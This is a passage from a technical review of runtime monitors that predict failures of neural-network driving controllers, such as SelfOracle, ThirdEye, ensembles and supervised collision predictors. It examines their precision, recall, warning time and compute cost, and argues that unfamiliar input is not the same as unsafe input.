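The paper prints 33 instead of 68. The average of several F3 scores can differ from the F3 of the average precision and recall, so this alone does not prove a mistake. But the printed scores for one, two and three seconds before a failure are 33, 32 and 33 under both window rules, even though precision and recall differ between the rules, which looks like a copying error. With 68, SelfOracle's overall F3 would be about 69 instead of 57, and ThirdEye's lead would shrink from 28 points to 16. The conference slides by Stocco and colleagues also give 57.

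### Disagreement among controllers as a rival signal

Grewal and colleagues added two monitors that estimate how uncertain the steering angle is. A deep ensemble is several copies of DAVE-2 trained from different random starting weights. Every copy receives the same camera image, and the score is the variance of their steering angles. If five copies output 2.0°, 2.1°, 1.9°, 2.0° and 2.0°, the variance is 0.004. If they output 2°, −3°, 5°, 0° and 6°, the mean is still 2°, but the variance is 10.8.

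MC-Dropout gets a similar range of answers by running a single controller several times, with random units switched off in each run. This requires adding dropout layers to the controller, whereas an ensemble needs no change to the network's design.

Grewal and colleagues used the heatmap derivative for ThirdEye and the variational autoencoder for SelfOracle. Their version of the benchmarks contains 265 failures instead of 349, and they do not explain the difference. The table compares the F3 scores in the two studies.

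| Benchmark | ThirdEye, 2022 | SelfOracle, 2022 | ThirdEye, 2024 | SelfOracle, 2024 | Ensemble of 50, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme weather | 80 | 33 (68 by the formula) | 66 | 92 | 100 |
| Moderate weather | 80 | 69 | 47 | 76 | 90 |
| Mutants | 96 | 69 | 84 | 57 | 93 |
| Average | 85 | 57 | 66 | 75 | 94 |

The reversal occurred only in the weather results. ThirdEye still performed much better on mutants, which supports the argument that a monitor with access to the controller can detect faults that a camera-image monitor misses. Average recall did not reverse either, as the next table shows.

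| Monitor and study | Target false positive rate | Precision | Recall | F3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, 2022 | 5% | 44% | 99% | 85 |
| SelfOracle, 2022 | 5% | 31% | 86% | 57 |
| ThirdEye, 2024 | 5% | 24% | 88% | 66 |
| SelfOracle, 2024 | 1% | 60% | 79% | 75 |
| MC-Dropout, 32 runs | 1% | 37% | 92% | 76 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 0.1% | 78% | 94% | 90 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 0.1% | 96% | 94% | 94 |

ThirdEye still predicted more failures than SelfOracle in 2024, but it lost its lead because its precision fell while SelfOracle's nearly doubled.

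### Why the ranking changed

SelfOracle's improvement may come largely from its threshold. In 2022 it raised about 2.2 false alarms for every correct one. Lowering the target false-alarm rate from 5% to 1% should cut false alarms to a fifth, or about 0.45 per correct alarm if recall stays the same. Precision would then be 69%, not far from the 60% that Grewal and colleagues measured.

The threshold cannot explain ThirdEye's decline, because its target was 5% in both studies. Grewal and colleagues attribute the changed results to the length of the windows. ThirdEye's original test used 15 frames for every one-second window, but the three benchmarks came from computers that ran the simulator at different frame rates. The SelfOracle recordings have 10 to 12 frames per second, so 15 frames last 1.25 to 1.5 seconds. Grewal and colleagues instead calculated each simulation's true frame rate.

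A shorter window contains fewer frames, so its maximum is less likely to pass a given threshold, although the threshold changes too. A lap also contains more windows. Going from 15 frames to 10 produces 50% more windows and, at a constant false positive rate, 50% more false alarms. ThirdEye's false alarms per correct alarm rose by more than that, by a factor of 1.8 on extreme weather, 3.8 on moderate weather and 2.9 on mutants. The smaller number of failures would also raise these ratios, but the two changes together still seem too small to explain the results on moderate weather and mutants. The rest of the decline has no clear explanation without the frame rates and the raw counts.

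Choosing settings by their results also distorted the comparison. Grewal and colleagues picked the target rate that worked best for each monitor. They also tried 63 combinations of dropout rate and number of runs, and 30 ensembles, and reported the best three of each kind. They used only one configuration each for SelfOracle and ThirdEye, so reporting the best three favoured the dropout and ensemble monitors.

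But it is unlikely to explain all of the ensembles' lead. They performed well at all five target rates, and an ensemble of only five controllers beat SelfOracle by 15 points. The differences between the ensembles and both older monitors were statistically significant, while the difference between MC-Dropout and SelfOracle was not.

### The ensembles did not drive the failing cars

The ensembles and MC-Dropout needed newly trained controllers. Grewal and colleagues trained these controllers on more than 32,000 images of sunny conditions and on examples of a car recovering its position. They kept only those that could drive several laps without failing. SelfOracle and ThirdEye used the original DAVE-2 models from the earlier studies.

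The failures, however, came from existing recordings of the original controller, and the retrained controllers only processed the images. An ensemble in control of the car might succeed where the original controller failed, or fail somewhere else, so these experiments do not show how well an ensemble's uncertainty would predict its own failures.

The results on mutants need particular care for the same reason. Grewal and colleagues describe training only sound controllers for the ensembles. The ensemble's score on a mutant's drive therefore appears to measure how much several sound controllers disagree about the images the mutant encountered. Such a score, like SelfOracle's, contains no information from inside the mutant.

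Nevertheless, the ensemble of 50 scored 93 on the mutants, compared with 84 for ThirdEye and 57 for SelfOracle. Good controllers may produce different outputs for images taken from an awkward position on the road, even when an autoencoder reconstructs those images well. If so, a monitor can predict many of a faulty controller's failures without using that controller's heatmap.

Advani found a similar pattern in LaneSegNet, a network that maps the lanes around a car. A predictor that used the network's internal representations to find bad maps reached an AUROC of 0.780, while one that used only the finished maps reached 0.825. Unlike the ensembles, both predictors learned from labelled errors, but neither result suggests that a useful signal has to come from inside the network.

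### False alarms from the same three laps

Both later studies set their thresholds using three nominal laps, one for each benchmark, which the original DAVE-2 drove in sunshine. Stocco and colleagues and Grewal and colleagues also report counting false positives in nominal simulations, but neither paper describes separate nominal laps for this count. The same laps therefore appear to have been used both to set the thresholds and to count false alarms.

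Testing the threshold on the same lap used to fit it makes the test too easy. If a designer fits a threshold so that 5% of a lap's windows exceed it, about 5% of them will, unless the fitted curve is poor. The result does not show how many false alarms the monitor would raise on the next lap.

Both papers also report measuring precision in anomalous conditions, which seems to contradict their description of the false positives. They use these conditions to explain why precision is lower than the 95% expected from a 5% target. But a 5% target does not imply 95% precision, because precision also depends on how many failures there are to predict.

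The published precision figures are consistent with false alarms coming from nominal laps. Suppose each recorded drive is compared with one nominal lap that has five false alarms, and the monitor predicts every failure. A mutant's drive averages 11.5 failures, so precision would be 11.5 / 16.5, or 70%. A weather drive averages 2.3, so precision would be 2.3 / 7.3, or 32%. The heatmap derivative's precision in 2022 was 69% on mutants, 34% on moderate weather and 30% on extreme weather. The higher precision on mutants may therefore mean only that mutants fail more often.

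If the studies counted this way, their precision does not measure whether an alarm distinguishes dangerous moments from safe ones within a drive. A simple rain detector that sounded throughout every rainy lap would predict every failure in rain, and the harmless minutes of rain would not count against it, because false alarms would be counted only on sunny laps. The same would be true of a monitor that sounded continuously whenever a mutant was driving.

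ThirdEye may have come close to this on the mutants. Stocco and colleagues attribute its steady results to a relatively high level of internal uncertainty that is always present in these faulty controllers. Such a monitor could still help a developer reject a badly trained controller before it goes on the road, but a driver needs to know when the next failure is coming. The 2020 study came closer to testing this because it counted false alarms during the safe parts of the altered drives. Its 28% precision for SelfOracle and the 60% from 2024 therefore probably measure different things.

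### Warnings one, two and three seconds ahead

Grewal and colleagues checked how early the alarms come by testing one-second windows at one, two and three seconds before each failure. The table gives the average recall over the three benchmarks.

| Monitor | 1 second | 2 seconds | 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle | 94% | 79% | 64% |
| ThirdEye | 93% | 89% | 82% |
| MC-Dropout, 32 runs | 98% | 95% | 83% |
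| Ensemble of 5 | 100% | 97% | 84% |
| Ensemble of 50 | 100% | 99% | 84% |

With one second of warning, SelfOracle and ThirdEye predicted almost the same share of failures, but SelfOracle's better precision gave it an F3 of 89 against ThirdEye's 69. With three seconds, their F3 scores were nearly equal, at 61 for SelfOracle and 62 for ThirdEye. The reversed ranking therefore depends on the warning time as well as the weather. If a fallback needs three seconds, SelfOracle has no advantage in F3 and misses twice as many failures as ThirdEye.

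SelfOracle's recall fell most on the mutants, from 82% at one second to 49% at two and 41% at three. ThirdEye's fell only from 99% to 91%. Stocco and colleagues describe a mutant that missed a right-hand bend and drove straight off the road. The heatmap derivative rose above its threshold a few seconds before the car left the road, while the camera images still showed an ordinary bend in sunshine. SelfOracle's reconstruction error rose above its threshold only once the car had left the road.

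Failures were hardest to predict three seconds ahead in the moderate weather benchmark. The monitors in the 2024 comparison predicted 62% to 79% of them, and an ensemble of ten controllers did best. In extreme weather, the ensembles predicted every failure three seconds ahead. Strong changes in light and weather are visible long before the car leaves the road, which makes an early alarm easier.

The same effect may explain why SelfOracle seemed to predict failures even further ahead in the 2020 study. Stocco, Weiss and colleagues found that its performance declined only slightly when it had to predict failures up to 60 frames, or about six seconds, in advance. They advise caution because the weather in their simulations changed smoothly. It followed a 60-second cycle, so conditions six seconds before a failure were often nearly as bad as at the moment of failure. The monitor may have detected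 the bad weather rather than anything specific to the coming failure.

None of the three studies connected an alarm to the brakes or to a backup controller. They measured how often a score was above its threshold at a given time. The claim that three seconds is enough comes from earlier work. With a fallback connected, the car might slow down after a correct alarm and avoid the failure, but after a false alarm it might slow down unnecessarily or even create a new danger.

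### What the monitors cost to run

A slow monitor uses up part of the warning time. Grewal and colleagues measured the computing time on 11,031 images from two nominal laps. They used an eight-core desktop processor and did not use the graphics card.

| Monitor | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|
| Ensemble of 5 | 2.5 |
| SelfOracle | 12.8 |
| MC-Dropout, 32 runs | 13.6 |
| Ensemble of 50 | 17.7 |
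| MC-Dropout, 128 runs | 46.9 |

ThirdEye took 105 times as long as the deep ensembles. Grewal and colleagues do not specify which ensemble they mean, but even 105 times the shortest ensemble time is about 260 milliseconds per image. A car at 30 mph covers 3.5 m in that time, compared with 17 cm in the time SelfOracle takes.

The ThirdEye paper had argued the opposite, that uncertainty measures generally take a lot of computation and may be too slow to use while driving. ThirdEye is slower mainly because SmoothGrad computes 20 gradients for each image, while an ensemble of five only runs a small network five times. The five networks can also run in parallel. A graphics card would speed up ThirdEye. Using fewer noisy copies of each image would also reduce the computation, but it would make the heatmaps noisier.

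ThirdEye takes 260 milliseconds per image, so it could score about four images a second, or roughly every third frame from the simulator. The published recall figures do not reflect this limitation, because the heatmaps came from recorded drives. Skipping frames would also change the heatmap derivative, so the designer would have to set a new threshold and remeasure recall at the lower frame rate.

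The monitors ranked differently on memory use. MC-Dropout used 635 MB, the ensemble of 50 used 1.37 GB, ThirdEye 7.3 GB and SelfOracle 27.6 GB. Each copy of DAVE-2 takes up about 4.7 MB, so much of the memory probably went to the surrounding software and stored images. SelfOracle's figure is surprisingly high for an autoencoder that works on small images, and a version written for a car might need far less.

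### Tests outside the Udacity simulator

All three studies used the same simulator, and two of them tested only DAVE-2 and its variants. Andrea Stocco and Paolo Tonella co-wrote all three, and the later studies reused earlier recordings. Agreement among the studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent teams would be. But reusing the recordings also revealed how much the results depend on window length and thresholds.

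Mao, Wu and colleagues (2026) independently tested parts of the approach in *Anomaly-Informed Confidence Calibration for Vision-Based Safety Prediction*. They used a DonkeyCar, a small self-driving model car, on an indoor track about 20 m long. They trained a variational autoencoder on normal driving, then introduced four problems: darkness, a blurred camera image, noise in the steering and throttle commands, and delays that sometimes froze the image.

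The autoencoder's reconstruction error distinguished these drives from nominal ones with an average AUROC of 0.83. The AUROC was highest for darkness, at 0.90, and about 0.80 to 0.81 for the other three conditions. MC-Dropout reached only 0.485, slightly worse than guessing. This is consistent with its success in the Udacity simulator, because Mao and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether the car will stay safe, not to the steering controller.

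Noisy commands affect the camera image only indirectly. Mao and colleagues explain that the commands push the car off its usual path until the view becomes unusual, which is why the reconstruction error can detect them. SelfOracle detected the mutants in the same way, often too late. The DonkeyCar test compared whole groups of frames and did not measure how long before a failure the error rose.

It also tested for changed conditions rather than danger. Mao and colleagues labelled a frame unsafe if the car was too far from the centre of the track. By this standard, the car was safe in 53% of nominal frames, 63% of dark frames and 71% of blurred frames. A monitor that flagged every dark or blurred frame would detect the changed conditions perfectly but often raise an alarm while the car was safe.

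A second part of the experiment is closer to failure prediction. The network that predicted the car's safety became overconfident when conditions changed, so Mao and colleagues used the reconstruction error to reduce its confidence. The gap between the network's confidence and its share of correct predictions was 0.162 when they averaged predictions over slightly altered copies of the image, and 0.116 when they also used the reconstruction error. The error therefore helped to show when the safety prediction was unreliable, though it did not itself measure danger.

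A test with a complete driving system was less encouraging. In *EvoEye*, Cheng, Briand and Xie (2026) built a monitor inspired by SelfOracle for Baidu's Apollo software in the CARLA simulator, but it reconstructed the messages between Apollo's modules instead of camera images. At a 5% target false positive rate, it flagged 11% of the frames in the last three seconds before a collision on a highway and 23% at an intersection. They set the thresholds on separate drives and counted false alarms in the safe frames of the test drives, which avoids two weaknesses of the later Udacity studies. The test is not a direct replication of SelfOracle because the monitor's input was different. Neither this test nor the DonkeyCar test included a heatmap monitor.

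## Why unfamiliar is not the same as unsafe

Even with a perfect measure of strangeness, a monitor still depends on premise 2, that what is unusual tends to lead to failure. A scene can be familiar or unfamiliar, and the car can get through it safely or fail, which gives four cases:

| Case | Driving example | Response of a monitor that detects unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | The controller follows a dry road in sunshine | No alarm, correctly |
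| Unfamiliar but safe | Snow covers the fields, but the road is clear and the car stays in its lane | False alarm |
| Familiar but unsafe | A badly trained controller drives straight on at an ordinary bend | Missed failure |
| Unfamiliar and unsafe | Heavy rain at night hides the lane markings and the car leaves the road | Correct alarm |

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 windows are unfamiliar and 20 of those precede a failure, while only 10 of the 900 familiar windows do. On average, an unfamiliar window is then 18 times as likely as a familiar one to precede a failure. Yet a monitor that flagged exactly the unfamiliar windows would miss 10 of the 30 failures, and 80 of its 100 alarms would be false. A better autoencoder could not improve these figures, because this monitor already identifies unfamiliar windows perfectly.

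### One score for every controller

Reconstruction error depends only on the image, not on the controller, so some wrong decisions are unavoidable. Suppose a sound controller and a faulty one process the same 1,000 images. The sound one outputs a dangerous steering angle on 50 of them, and the faulty one on the same 50 and 150 others. For each of those 150 images, an alarm would be false for the sound controller and silence would be a miss for the faulty one, so an input-only monitor must make at least 150 wrong decisions across the two controllers, whatever its threshold. On a real road, the two controllers would soon receive different images, which is how SelfOracle could detect mutants.

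False alarms become more common as controllers improve, because the monitor scores how unfamiliar an image is, regardless of how well the controller handles it. If engineers retrain only the controller until it handles snow, snowy images still score as high as before, but fewer of the alarms precede a failure.

### The argument against detecting unfamiliar input

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, argue that monitors should aim to detect a network's errors instead. They define the scope of a network *f* as the set of inputs for which its answer is correct:

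*D*(*f*) = {*x* : *f*(*x*) = Ω(*x*)}

Here Ω(*x*) is the right answer for input *x*. The ideal monitor rejects every input outside this set, so a different network needs a different monitor, whereas an ideal detector of unfamiliar input depends only on the task and the training data.

They also object that "unfamiliar" has no clear boundary. One of their image classifiers was right on 94% of ordinary photographs, but its accuracy fell to 80%, 55% and then 38% as they raised the brightness in three steps. It is hard to say at which step the photographs became unfamiliar, but anyone with the labels can check whether an answer is right.

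Guérin and colleagues used the known origin of each image to simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and measure how much it would achieve. They paired each of three familiar datasets with nine unfamiliar ones and tested two network designs. The unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, had altered brightness or sharpness, or contained deliberate attacks.

A network can't correctly classify a kind of object for which it has no label, so every alarm that a perfect detector of unfamiliar images raised on new objects was correct. The detector's median recall on these tests was still below 0.93, because it accepted familiar images that the network misclassified. Recall was lower for altered images and attacks, and many of those alarms were for images the network had classified correctly.

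Which monitor did best also depended on whether the target was the network's errors or unfamiliar images. Outside-the-Box, which checks whether a network's internal features fall within the range seen in training, caught the most errors of the six monitors compared, but it did not show this advantage in detecting unfamiliar images. A designer who chooses a monitor for its ability to recognise fog may therefore choose the wrong one for predicting failures.

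Guérin and colleagues suggest a simple improvement: fitting the monitor without the training images that the network misclassifies. One of their networks misclassified only 127 of its 50,000 training images. In tests with a simple version of Outside-the-Box, excluding misclassified images raised average recall from 0.75 to 0.77, while precision stayed at about 0.68. The equivalent for a heatmap monitor would be to discard nominal maps from moments when the car was drifting out of its lane.

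These experiments used image classifiers, for which a wrong answer is easy to define. In a vehicle, a wrong answer may do no harm. *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting* (Sharifi, Stocco and Briand, 2024) gives the example of a car that mistakes a horse-drawn carriage for a truck but keeps a safe distance from it. Detecting errors is closer to predicting misbehaviour than detecting unfamiliar input is, but an error does not always lead to misbehaviour.

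Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, raise a different objection, mainly to detectors that use a classifier's internal features or confidence. A network learns only the features its task requires. The researchers trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and gave it pictures of dogs. Its features for dogs overlapped heavily with those for cats, and a detector that measured distance between features reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Similarly, a controller that follows lane edges may have no features that distinguish a wet road from an icy one, so its internal signals could look normal on ice.

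Limiting the detector to the most informative features raised its AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average in tests with larger networks. But Li and colleagues needed examples of the unfamiliar images to choose those features, and the best features for detecting one kind of image made other kinds harder to detect. A designer who doesn't know what the next danger will look like therefore can't choose the features in advance.

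### Learning from success alone

The main argument for detecting unfamiliar input is that nobody can collect examples of every failure. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* with a robot arm that has to put a square on a peg. The same trained controller sometimes failed to pick up the square, dropped it early or late, or left it tilted on the peg. A classifier trained on some of these failures might miss the others. Collecting failures also takes time. Xu and colleagues cite an earlier project that needed about 2,000 robot runs, or roughly two hours, to train its failure classifier.

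This defence is compatible with Guérin and colleagues' argument. They also build their monitors without unsafe examples, but they object to judging a monitor by how well it detects unfamiliar input. A designer can fit a monitor to successful runs and still test it on real failures, as the SelfOracle and ThirdEye teams did.

Xu and colleagues' system, FAIL-Detect, learns from successful runs in two stages. The first turns the robot's observations, its planned actions or both into a score. The second uses conformal prediction to set a threshold that changes during the task.

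The most effective of the nine scores tested for FAIL-Detect was logpZO. It uses a flow model, a network that learns to transform observations from successful runs into normally distributed noise. The model turns a new observation into a noise vector *Z*, and the score is the squared length of that vector, |*Z*|². An ordinary observation might become (0.5, −1), with a score of 1.25, while an unusual one might become (4, 3), with a score of 25. With logpZO, FAIL-Detect detected failures more accurately and sooner than earlier methods, including the plan-consistency monitor STAC.

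None of the nine scores was an autoencoder's reconstruction error, so the results support learning from success in general rather than reconstruction specifically. The most similar score was random network distillation, which trains one network to copy the outputs of another whose random weights stay fixed. The score is the copying error, which should be low on familiar data and high elsewhere.

Some of the robot tests also show that unfamiliar conditions need not cause failure. In one test, the robot had to clean up a spill with a green towel, although its training data contained only white and grey ones. In another, it had to fold a crumpled towel with a blue spatula lying next to it. The robot could still succeed at both tasks, although it usually failed to fold the crumpled towel. An alarm triggered merely by the green towel or the spatula would have been false in the successful runs.

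Premise 2 is probably easier to satisfy for a robot arm that repeats one task than for a car on public roads. The arm's successful runs look much alike, so if it drops a square, the camera soon shows a scene that never occurs in them. But the scene is unfamiliar because the failure has already begun. The arm can stop at that point and call for help, whereas a car needs the alarm before it hits something.

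### Three monitors for one landing system

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) separates three kinds of monitor that are easy to confuse. An operating-condition monitor checks whether a system is working in the conditions its designers specified. An unfamiliar-input monitor compares the input with the training data. A model-error monitor checks the network's internal features or output for signs of a mistake.

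Traffic-sign examples from Hodge and colleagues illustrate the three kinds. For a car developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the operating conditions. A rare European sign that appears in only a few training images is an unfamiliar input. A model error occurs when the network has failed to learn a sign that was well represented in the training images.

In this scheme, SelfOracle is an unfamiliar-input monitor, and ThirdEye is a model-error monitor because its heatmaps come from the controller. Dario and colleagues separate the two kinds because a strange internal signal could mean either that the image was unusual or that the network misread an ordinary one. But ThirdEye's autoencoder still measures how unusual a heatmap is, so using the controller's internals does not guarantee that ThirdEye detects errors.

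They tested one monitor of each kind on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft:

- The operating-condition monitor checked the aircraft's position and angles. For example, the aircraft had to be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles away along the approach and could not roll more than 10° to either side.
- The unfamiliar-input monitor measured brightness, saturation, entropy and the amount of edges, and rejected an image if any of them was extreme compared with the training images.
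- The model-error monitor rejected an image if the network's internal features fell outside the range recorded for correct detections.

The test set contained 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways that were not in the training data. The network made an error on 20.2% of the images. Dario and colleagues report rejections as shares of all images, and the shares below are calculated from those figures.

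| Monitor | Images with an error that it rejected | Images without an error that it rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% |
| Unfamiliar input | 20% | 19% |
| Model error | 20% | 8% |
| All three together | 48% | 39% |

The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected images at almost the same rate whether the network had handled them correctly or not, so its alarms were a poor guide to errors. The model-error monitor caught about as many errors with fewer than half as many false rejections. The two monitors mostly caught different errors, so together they caught nearly half of them, but they also rejected 39% of the images that the network had handled correctly.

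Dario and colleagues then altered the images with fog, noise, blur and extra brightness. In the heaviest fog, the network made errors on 29% of the images. The unfamiliar-input monitor rejected 96% of those, but also 94% of the foggy images on which the network made no error. It detected the fog but not which foggy images would cause errors. In the strongest noise, the network made errors on 82% of the images and the monitor rejected all of them, which is reasonable. Whether premise 2 holds therefore depends on how well a given network performs under a given change.

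An autoencoder's error is a less crude measure than four simple image properties and might have done better on the ordinary images. But even a perfect detector of unfamiliar input would have rejected every fog image. Dario and colleagues consider many rejections acceptable in fog because such conditions are rare, but conclude that all three kinds of monitor still reject too many good images for safety-critical use.

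### When the danger comes from traffic

In the Udacity experiments, the danger came from the weather, the light or the controller itself, but on a public road it often comes from other vehicles that look ordinary. A speed of 30 m/s is normal on a motorway and a gap of 10 m is normal in slow traffic, but together they leave a third of a second before impact if the vehicle ahead is standing still. To detect this danger, a monitor would have to learn that the two rarely occur together, and the combination would have to raise its score above the threshold.

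The Apollo test by Cheng and colleagues involved this kind of danger. In the highway scenario, six vehicles overtake, cut in or brake suddenly. At the intersection, five vehicles turn or cross the car's path. They tested the reconstruction monitor, which learned from collision-free frames, and a supervised predictor, which learned from frames labelled as safe or dangerous. Both used Apollo's internal messages, such as the positions of detected vehicles and the planned path.

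The table gives the results per frame, with thresholds set for a 5% false positive rate.

| Scenario and monitor | Recall | Precision | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway, reconstruction | 11.1% | 5.7% | 0.579 |
| Highway, supervised | 48.9% | 21.7% | 0.774 |
| Intersection, reconstruction | 23.4% | 32.6% | 0.714 |
| Intersection, supervised | 64.8% | 71.1% | 0.918 |

On the highway, the reconstruction monitor was only slightly better than guessing. Its precision and recall imply that it flagged 11% of the dangerous frames and about 7% of the safe ones, which was more than the target.

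The same monitor looks much better at detecting collisions when whole drives are counted instead of frames, but it also appears to raise a false alarm in almost every safe drive. On the highway, it raised at least one alarm in 24 of the 25 drives that ended in a collision, and the published precision implies that it did so in all 50 safe drives too. At the intersection, it missed 17 of 99 collisions and raised an alarm in 32 of 33 safe drives. The supervised predictor missed only one collision across both scenarios, but it too raised a false alarm in most of the safe drives, 42 of 50 on the highway and 26 of 33 at the intersection.

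More data helped the supervised predictor but hardly helped the reconstruction monitor. Cheng and colleagues added six hours of simulation per scenario, focusing on situations that exposed a monitor's errors. The supervised predictor's F1 score rose from 30 to 34 on the highway and from 68 to 72 at the intersection. The reconstruction monitor's score fell from 7.5 to 6.6 on the highway and rose from 27 to 29 at the intersection. More examples can improve the reconstruction monitor's model of safe driving, but its training doesn't use the difference between a near miss and a collision.

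A test by Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, was kinder to SelfOracle. Their tool, Foresee, looks for near misses in simulated drives that ended safely. It works in three steps:

1. It ranks moments in the drive by how close another vehicle or a pedestrian came to the car's path, or could have come after a small change.
2. It cuts out a short clip around each of the highest-ranked moments.
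3. It replays each clip with small changes, such as a different vehicle model or steering angle for the nearest road user, and counts the collisions.

For comparison, they replaced the first step with SelfOracle's reconstruction error or with a random choice. They used two driving systems, InterFuser and Transfuser, in sunny weather, and examined up to four ten-second clips per drive. The table shows the average number of collisions over three repetitions.

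| Method of choosing moments | InterFuser | Transfuser | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 32.7 | 20.7 | 53.3 |
| SelfOracle | 65.0 | 23.3 | 88.3 |
| Foresee | 93.7 | 28.3 | 122.0 |

Foresee found 38% more collisions than SelfOracle, but SelfOracle found 66% more than random choice. Reconstruction error was therefore related to traffic danger in these drives, possibly because a nearby vehicle fills more of the camera image, which would make the image harder to reconstruct. However, nearly all of SelfOracle's advantage over random choice came from InterFuser.

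Like XMutant, Foresee chooses moments to test, which is easier than raising an alarm on the road. It also got the exact positions and speeds of all road users from the simulator, while a real car has to estimate them from its sensors.

### Forecasting the safety margin

Sharifi and colleagues avoid the question of unfamiliarity by predicting the safety requirement itself. One of their examples is an aircraft that taxis along a runway and must stay within 5 m of the centreline. A neural network estimates the aircraft's distance from the line using camera images, and the steering system uses that estimate. The safety metric is

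*y* = |actual distance from the centreline| − 5 m

The metric *y* is negative while the aircraft is safe and reaches zero when the aircraft violates the requirement. At 3 m from the line, *y* is −2. A forecasting model predicts the next values of *y* from its recent values, the network's recent outputs, and conditions such as cloud cover and the angle of the sun. The model doesn't need the network's training data or internal features, which a company that buys the network from a supplier may not have.

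The model predicts a range of outcomes, and the monitor bases its alarm on the bad end of that range. Suppose the most likely value of *y* in two seconds is −0.8, but *y* has a 5% chance of exceeding 0.3. A monitor using the 95th percentile would raise the alarm, while one using the most likely value would not.

This approach can handle both kinds of mismatch between unfamiliar and unsafe. If the aircraft taxis steadily through unusual fog, *y* stays well below zero and no alarm is needed. If a faulty network steers it towards the edge in sunshine, *y* rises even though every image looks ordinary. Sharifi and colleagues tested four forecasting models on the taxiing system and on a lane-keeping car. The Temporal Fusion Transformer, a network for forecasting time series, was the most accurate of the four at predicting imminent violations when it looked ahead only as far as the minimum reaction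 time.

However, someone has to define the metric, and the vehicle has to measure it while driving. The runway example uses satellite positioning to measure the distance from the centreline. A car would need an equally reliable measurement of its position in the lane. Each forecast also covers only one requirement, so even a perfect forecast of the distance from the centreline would not warn of a fuel truck parked on it.

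### What the alternatives cost

Supervised predictors need failures to learn from, and in practice most of these have to come from a simulator. Six hours of simulation gave Cheng and colleagues 36 highway collisions and 137 intersection collisions for training. A real car that failed once in 1,000 hours would need about 36,000 hours to produce 36 failures. Simulation studies can still take a lot of computing time. The comparison by Sharifi and colleagues took more than 7,500 GPU hours, and Naziri and Stocco's exhaustive search of the InterFuser drives for possible collisions took about 43 days. Both were research comparisons, so building a single monitor should take less.

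Simulated failures are also far more frequent than real ones. About 15% of the intersection frames in the test by Cheng and colleagues preceded a collision, which helps explain the supervised predictor's 71% precision. If only one frame in 1,000 preceded a collision, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 1%. Training on labelled failures can help a monitor rank dangerous moments above safe ones, but most of its alarms can still be false when failures are rare.

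The more serious drawback is that a predictor can miss failures of kinds absent from its training data. Cheng and colleagues collected the dangerous frames that the first version of their predictor had missed. After further training on situations chosen to expose its errors, the predictor detected 31% of these frames on the highway and 48% at the intersection. The missed frames came from the same two traffic scenarios as the training data, so a pedestrian on the highway or an overturned truck could be even harder to detect.

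Such cases are the best remaining reason to monitor for unfamiliar input. A reconstruction monitor can give an overturned truck a high score without having been trained on one, although it may still miss the truck if it reconstructs it well or if averaging over the image hides the error. Designers could therefore combine the two approaches, but this would produce more false alarms. If each monitor had a 5% false positive rate and their errors were independent, at least one would sound in almost 10% of safe windows.

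The designer could accept more false alarms from the reconstruction monitor if it triggered only a mild response and left emergency braking to the collision predictor.
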